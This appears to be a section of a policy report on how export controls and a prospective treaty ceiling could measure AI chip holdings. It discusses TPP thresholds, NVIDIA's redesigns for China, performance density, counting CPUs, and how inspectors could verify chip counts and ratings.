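US export controls show how quickly a maker can respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Traffic to the chip's DRAM did not count towards the 600 GB/s. A maker could therefore avoid the control by bringing either number below its threshold, without limiting memory speed.

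Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that NVIDIA had lowered the link speed from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 400 GB/s on its replacement, the A800. The A800 went into production in the company's third quarter, which ended in October, the month the rule came out. NVIDIA had estimated that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales to China in that quarter. It later designed the H800, a version of the H100 for China, around the same limit.

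An analyst Lee quoted called the slower links a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips just outside the 2022 limits could be nearly as good for training as those it had controlled. Both could be right, since slower links can be a handicap but make little difference to the result.

The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed condition. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so it now needed a licence. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but NVIDIA disclosed in late October that it already applied to the A800 and H800 (Fortune, 2023). The change did not affect chips already sold, and Harithas's projection for the end of 2025 still included 790,000 A800s and H800s in China. A ceiling on holdings would have counted all of them.

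NVIDIA then did something similar with a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of 5,285, about 10% above the limit of 4,800. For China, NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D, with 11% fewer cores and a TPP of 4,707, 2% below the limit. Testers found it roughly 10% slower than the original in AI work (Tom's Hardware, *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*, 2024). The RTX 4090D kept all 24 GB of memory and the same bandwidth, because the threshold covered neither.

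The article originally said that a new US limit of 70 weighted teraflops banned the 4090D. This was wrong because the limit is in Adjusted Peak Performance, which applies to whole computers and to 64-bit arithmetic, and the card reaches only 1.15 teraflops in 64-bit. A specialist publication confused two official units, so drafters should be careful about adding another with a similar name.

The 2022 rule was easy to design around partly because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. The policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted for chips such as the H200 instead requires a chip to pass both the TPP test and the bandwidth test, so a maker cannot qualify by cutting just one specification. Separate ceilings on a stock of chips have the same advantage.

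### Performance density

The 2023 rule also added thresholds for performance density (TPP per square millimetre of logic die). The area includes the caches on the processor dies but not the separate memory stacks. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones with the same total performance.

The H100's die is commonly listed at 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. If NVIDIA sold the same design in quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the 5.92 at which BIS controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

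A second, lower class covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly misses both sets of thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, and its density is 2.9 if its die is the same size as the H100's.

A density metric gives makers an incentive to lower a chip's density by using more silicon for the same performance. The extra silicon is usually wasteful, but extra cache would add area and also speed up some work. Density is also hard to check from public sources, since CSET could not find the die area of some chips in its analysis.

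A ceiling on total TPP does not need a density measure. Four quarter-size chips have the same combined TPP as one whole chip, so splitting a chip does not help the holder stay under the ceiling. Density would only be useful for deciding which chips are too weak or too old to count.

### From a threshold to a total

The lessons from export controls apply only in part to a ceiling on totals. At a threshold, a small change in a chip can determine whether it can be sold. NVIDIA cut the RTX 4090's TPP by 11% and kept a product it could sell in China. Under a ceiling on total TPP, the same cut would let a holder have 112 cards instead of 100. The holder would have the same total TPP and 12% more memory, a gain for which few makers would design a new product.

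A ceiling on a holder's total TPP would still give makers a reason to lower TPP relative to other specifications. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for a TPP threshold, would suit a ceiling just as well. Once a chip is below a threshold, its maker gains nothing by cutting TPP further, whereas under a ceiling every further cut at the same bandwidth would let the holder have more chips.

Makers would respond only if enough of their customers were near a ceiling. A treaty that capped holdings in a few small countries would probably not justify a special chip, but one that capped both the United States and China would cover most of the market. NVIDIA thought the A800 worthwhile when $400 million of quarterly sales was at risk. However, the A800 was a modified version of an existing chip, and a processor with a new balance of arithmetic and memory would presumably take much longer to develop.

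Some treaty designs would bring back per-chip thresholds. If the parties limited the number of chips and allowed at most 16,000 TPP per chip, makers would aim for a TPP just below 16,000 and compete on memory and links. If the parties ignored chips below a certain TPP, makers would aim just under that floor. This is another reason to set the floor very low or to add up all the chips at a site.

### When the definition reaches ordinary processors

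A definition based on performance also catches products its drafters did not have in mind. CSET has reviewed more than 900 AI chip products against the US thresholds, including central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server. It found that Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon CPUs might need an expedited one.

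BIS probably did not intend its thresholds to cover CPUs, since its list of example chips names GPUs, TPUs and several other types but not CPUs. CPU makers have been adding circuits that multiply matrices, partly because moving data to a separate AI chip takes time. CSET therefore expects more CPUs to cross the thresholds.

A ceiling that counted every chip above a low performance floor would have a much larger effect. If a cloud company had 200,000 CPUs with a TPP of 1,600 each, they would count as about 20,000 H100-equivalents, even if the company used them for websites and databases. As far as CSET knew, AI companies that use CPUs mostly run models on them rather than train new ones, so counting CPUs in full would make little sense for a ceiling on training.

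The TPP of a CPU is also a matter of interpretation. Makers rarely publish it, so CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Many CPUs have both a base speed and a higher "boost" speed, and BIS had not specified which to use. For a CPU with a base speed of 2 GHz and a boost speed of 3 GHz, using the boost speed would give a TPP 50% higher.

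Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, exclude CPUs and consumer graphics cards from their analysis of treaty enforcement and say more research is needed on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. A treaty could also exclude CPUs at first, then count any CPU model whose performance came close to that of the AI chips then in use. Without such a clause, makers could keep AI circuits out of the total by moving them into CPUs.

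### What inspectors can establish

Whichever unit is used, inspectors first have to find the chips, record them and make sure they stay where they are. Governments could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and using security cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but existing chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering.

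Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but the comparison has no category for testing how fast the chips run. Checking a chip count takes little beyond inspections and a registry, while performance units need more checks, as the next table shows. H100-equivalents need the same checks as the specification they are calculated from.

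| Check | What it establishes | Chip count | TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and serial numbers | How many chips there are, and whether they are the same ones as before | needed | needed | needed |
| Model and version | Which specifications apply | only to confirm that it is an AI chip | needed | needed |
| Published specifications | Rated speed and memory | – | needed | needed |
| Test of the memory fitted | Capacity of that particular chip | – | – | useful |
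| Benchmark run | The least that the chip can do | – | useful | useful for bandwidth |

Public information already allows a partial count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. The gap matters more for a cap on performance than for a cap on chip count, because a million untraced chips could be anything from 150,000 H100-equivalents if they were H20s to 3.8 million if they were B300s.

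Supply-chain records would help inspectors identify chip models. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, while three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory. A registry that began at the packaging plant could list each chip's serial number, model and memory. Inspectors would then only have to match serial numbers to tell whether an A100 has 40 or 80 GB. The registry would leave out Huawei's chips unless China also opened its own factories' records.

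A chip's rated speed is harder to verify than its model. CSET notes that even chip factories lack the technology to work out a chip's TPP from its design files, so they mostly rely on what customers tell them. An inspector looking at a finished package has much less information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip until someone the bureau trusts shows otherwise, and the customer's word is not enough. An approved or authorised designer can do this with a data sheet or a statement of the chip's TPP and density. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company can state that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

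The factory can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process fits per square millimetre. A treaty body could check the area by opening a sample chip, so it would not have to trust the maker's claims about speed. But transistor count is only a rough measure of what a chip can do. The H20 is a cut-down H100, so the two should have about the same number of transistors, yet the H100's TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

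A benchmark run gives inspectors better evidence of speed. It can show that a chip's rating is too low, but it cannot prove that the chip can do no more than its rating. If a chip rated at 1,000 teraFLOP/s reaches 1,200 in a test, the rating is too low. If it reaches 700, the rating may still be right, because chips normally run below their peak and the test software may be poor.

Such tests would matter more under a ceiling than they do now. Makers now want to publish high figures because fast chips sell, which is one reason BIS can reasonably rely on the highest published claim. But customers near a TPP ceiling would prefer chips with low official ratings, so a maker could gain sales by understating its chips' speed. Companies that make chips for their own use, such as Google with its TPUs, already have less need to advertise high figures.

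Testing also requires inspectors to run software on the holder's machines, which many governments and companies would resist. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet. To apply this to ratings, inspectors could take a few randomly chosen chips to a laboratory that all parties trust. The laboratory could measure speed and memory bandwidth once per model, and inspectors on site would only have to confirm the model.

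### Hardware capacity or current setting

A laboratory result applies to the rest of the stock only if the other chips run at the same settings. Makers often sell slower versions of a chip by switching off part of it, and some do this in ways that they or the owner could reverse. The treaty must therefore specify whether to count such a chip by what its hardware can do or by how fast it currently runs.

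The 2022 export rule counted hardware capacity, at least for link speed. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the specified speed, so limiting the A800's links in software would not have exempted it. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, and a spokesperson attributed this to the chip's hardware in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

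The current definition of TPP is less clear on this point. It refers to the highest speed theoretically possible but assumes that this is the highest speed the maker claims. The two can differ, as with the RTX 4090D, which had a published TPP of 4,707. NVIDIA never fully locked the chip, and Tom's Hardware reported that owners could run it as fast as an RTX 4090, which is over the limit.

In another example, CSET describes how Intel first disabled an AI-related feature of its Alder Lake CPUs in microcode, the low-level software that controls a processor, and later disabled it physically. An inspector could not tell the two versions apart by looking. The maker's production records would show which chips had the permanent change, and the laboratory could test a sample.

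A ceiling should normally count hardware capacity rather than current settings. If a treaty counted current settings, a holder allowed 50,000 H100-equivalents could comply by setting 100,000 H100s to half speed, then double its computing power between inspections without acquiring another chip. But a chip whose disabled circuits nobody can restore should count as the slower chip it has become, because otherwise every H20 would count as an H100.

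The main objection to this rule is that it gives holders no credit for accepting limits that might be useful. Scher and Thiergart think restricting the links out of a group of chips is promising. Their example is 128 chips with fast links to each other but an outside connection only fast enough for text. Such a group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five restrict links and two limit a chip's speed or number formats.

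The parties could give such chips a lower weight as long as inspectors can monitor the limit continuously, with cameras or a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip. If monitoring failed, the chips would return to full weight, and a holder at its ceiling would immediately exceed it. The treaty would therefore need a short grace period for equipment failures, during which the holder would have to switch the chips off.
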